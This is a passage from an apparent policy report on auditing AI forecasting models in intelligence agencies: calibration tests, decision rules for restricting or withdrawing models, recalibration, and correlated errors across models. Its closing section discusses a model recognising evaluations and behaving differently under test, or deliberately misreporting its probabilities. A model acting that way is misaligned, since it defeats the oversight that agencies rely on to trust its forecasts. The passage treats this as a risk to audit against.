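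One office may need years to collect this many forecasts. The Canadian division had about 220 scored forecasts a year. At that rate, an office with a fifth of its forecasts near 80% would need about three years to collect 137 of them and nearly nine to collect 384. An auditor can get an answer sooner by testing forecasts at all levels together for a single fault, such as probabilities that are ten points too extreme. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined test, so the auditor should still check each level as the record grows.

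### Deciding what to do with the model

The agency needs to decide in advance which results will lead it to correct, restrict or withdraw the model. Otherwise the official who bought the model can always ask for a few more months of data. U.S. Code already requires the director of national intelligence to set policies that include conditions for retraining or retiring models based on their performance. An amended text of the U.S. Code adds standards for testing, and names translation and recognising objects among the uses they should cover. Neither version mentions calibrated forecasts. An agency might adopt rules like these:

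| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Less than a 10% chance that the calibration gap is luck | Restrict: analysts set the probabilities, and the model's own go only into the sealed record |
| Less than a 5% chance, and the model still discriminates better than the baseline | Recalibrate, then test the correction on new claims |
| No better than the baseline on a subject after an agreed number of claims | Withdraw the model from that subject |
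| Sealed records missing or altered | Stop using the model's probabilities until someone explains why |

Suppose the model that drafted the port assessment now has 140 resolved claims near 80%, including the port claim, and 98 of them (70%) came true. If the claims were independent, a well-calibrated model would have less than a 1% chance of missing by at least this much, and the agency would recalibrate. But if the claims come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the chance is about 8%. Under these rules, the agency restricts the model and keeps collecting data.

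The 10% rule makes the agency more likely to restrict a good model, but the consequences are mild because analysts already know how to set probabilities. If the agency waited for stronger evidence, it could spend months sending convoys to ports based on an inflated 80% probability. An agency with few analysts might still choose to wait.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tests the growing record ten times at regular intervals, a well-calibrated model has about a 19% chance of failing a 5% test at least once. The agency should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter.

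#### Correcting the model may not work

Yuan and colleagues fitted a standard recalibration formula to GPT-5.1's forecasts. It made the Brier score about 2% worse on new questions and increased one measure of inconsistency by 28%. Probabilities that add up to 100% can easily stop doing so when a formula adjusts each one separately. For instance, the formula that sharpened the Canadian forecasts turns three exclusive outcomes at 60%, 20% and 20% into about 71%, 4.5% and 4.5%, which add up to only 80%.

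They had more success with a small model trained to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind each one. It improved the Brier score by 9% and reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by less than 3%. A corrector like this would be a new forecaster, so an agency that added one would need to seal and score the corrected probabilities alongside the originals.

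### Where the scheme falls short

#### A new model restarts the record

If a vendor replaces its model every six months, an office that produces forecasts at the Canadian rate will have about 110 scored forecasts from each version, perhaps 22 of them near 80%. An agency could pay the vendor to keep an old version running so that it can build a longer record, but it would then be using an outdated model.

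Running both versions for a while is a better compromise. ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously harm another agency's work or degrade an assigned function. An agency could use a similar period before every model change to have the new version forecast all the open claims. If the two versions give nearly the same probabilities on several hundred claims, the auditor has some reason to carry the old record over. If they often differ by 15 percentage points, the new version should start with no record, even if the vendor calls it a minor update.

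#### One model repeats its errors

When forty analysts each write an assessment, some of their errors will cancel out. If one model writes all forty and overestimates the strength of governments under attack, it may repeat that error in every report on a civil war. A minister who reads five of those reports may take their agreement as confirmation.

Asking a second vendor's model helps less than it might seem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Spiro compares this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the measure exaggerates how similar the models' forecasts are, because a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. For example, if two forecasters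 answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

Tests on questions with known answers avoid that problem and also reveal shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got about 90% right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. In three of four sets of questions, averaging the models' estimates hardly reduced their shared bias.

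Copies of the same model are even less independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which used the card game Hanabi, copies failed together far more often than chance would predict. Using different models removed some of this excess, but not the part caused by some cases being harder for every model. An agency therefore shouldn't count agreement between models as a second source, but a second model is still useful because disagreement gives the analyst a reason to recheck the evidence.

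#### Secret and distant outcomes

Secrecy reduces the number of claims an agency can score. Some outcomes never come to light. Only a few people may have clearance to resolve a claim about a covert operation, and most of them will already know the forecast. If such claims are left out, the record will mostly show how the model performs on public events. The auditor should report how many claims went unresolved on each subject, so that readers don't take a good score on elections as a reason to trust forecasts about weapons programmes.

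Long-range forecasts have a similar problem, because a claim about 2035 will resolve long after the agency has retired the model. Consistency checks may be all an auditor has for these forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 such checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Consistency checks can reveal contradictions in a model's forecasts about the distant future, but consistent forecasts could still all be wrong.

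#### A model may recognise a test

The checks before release involve unusual requests, such as asking the same question ten times or asking for the opposite of a claim. A model that recognised these as tests might answer them more carefully than it drafts ordinary assessments. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out deliberate misreporting, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its decisions match its false probabilities.

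An agency can make the tests harder for a model to recognise by mixing them with routine work and wording them as an analyst would. It can't be sure that this has worked, so it shouldn't approve a model on test results alone. It should give the most weight to scores for the probabilities in live drafts, which it seals before anyone knows the outcomes.
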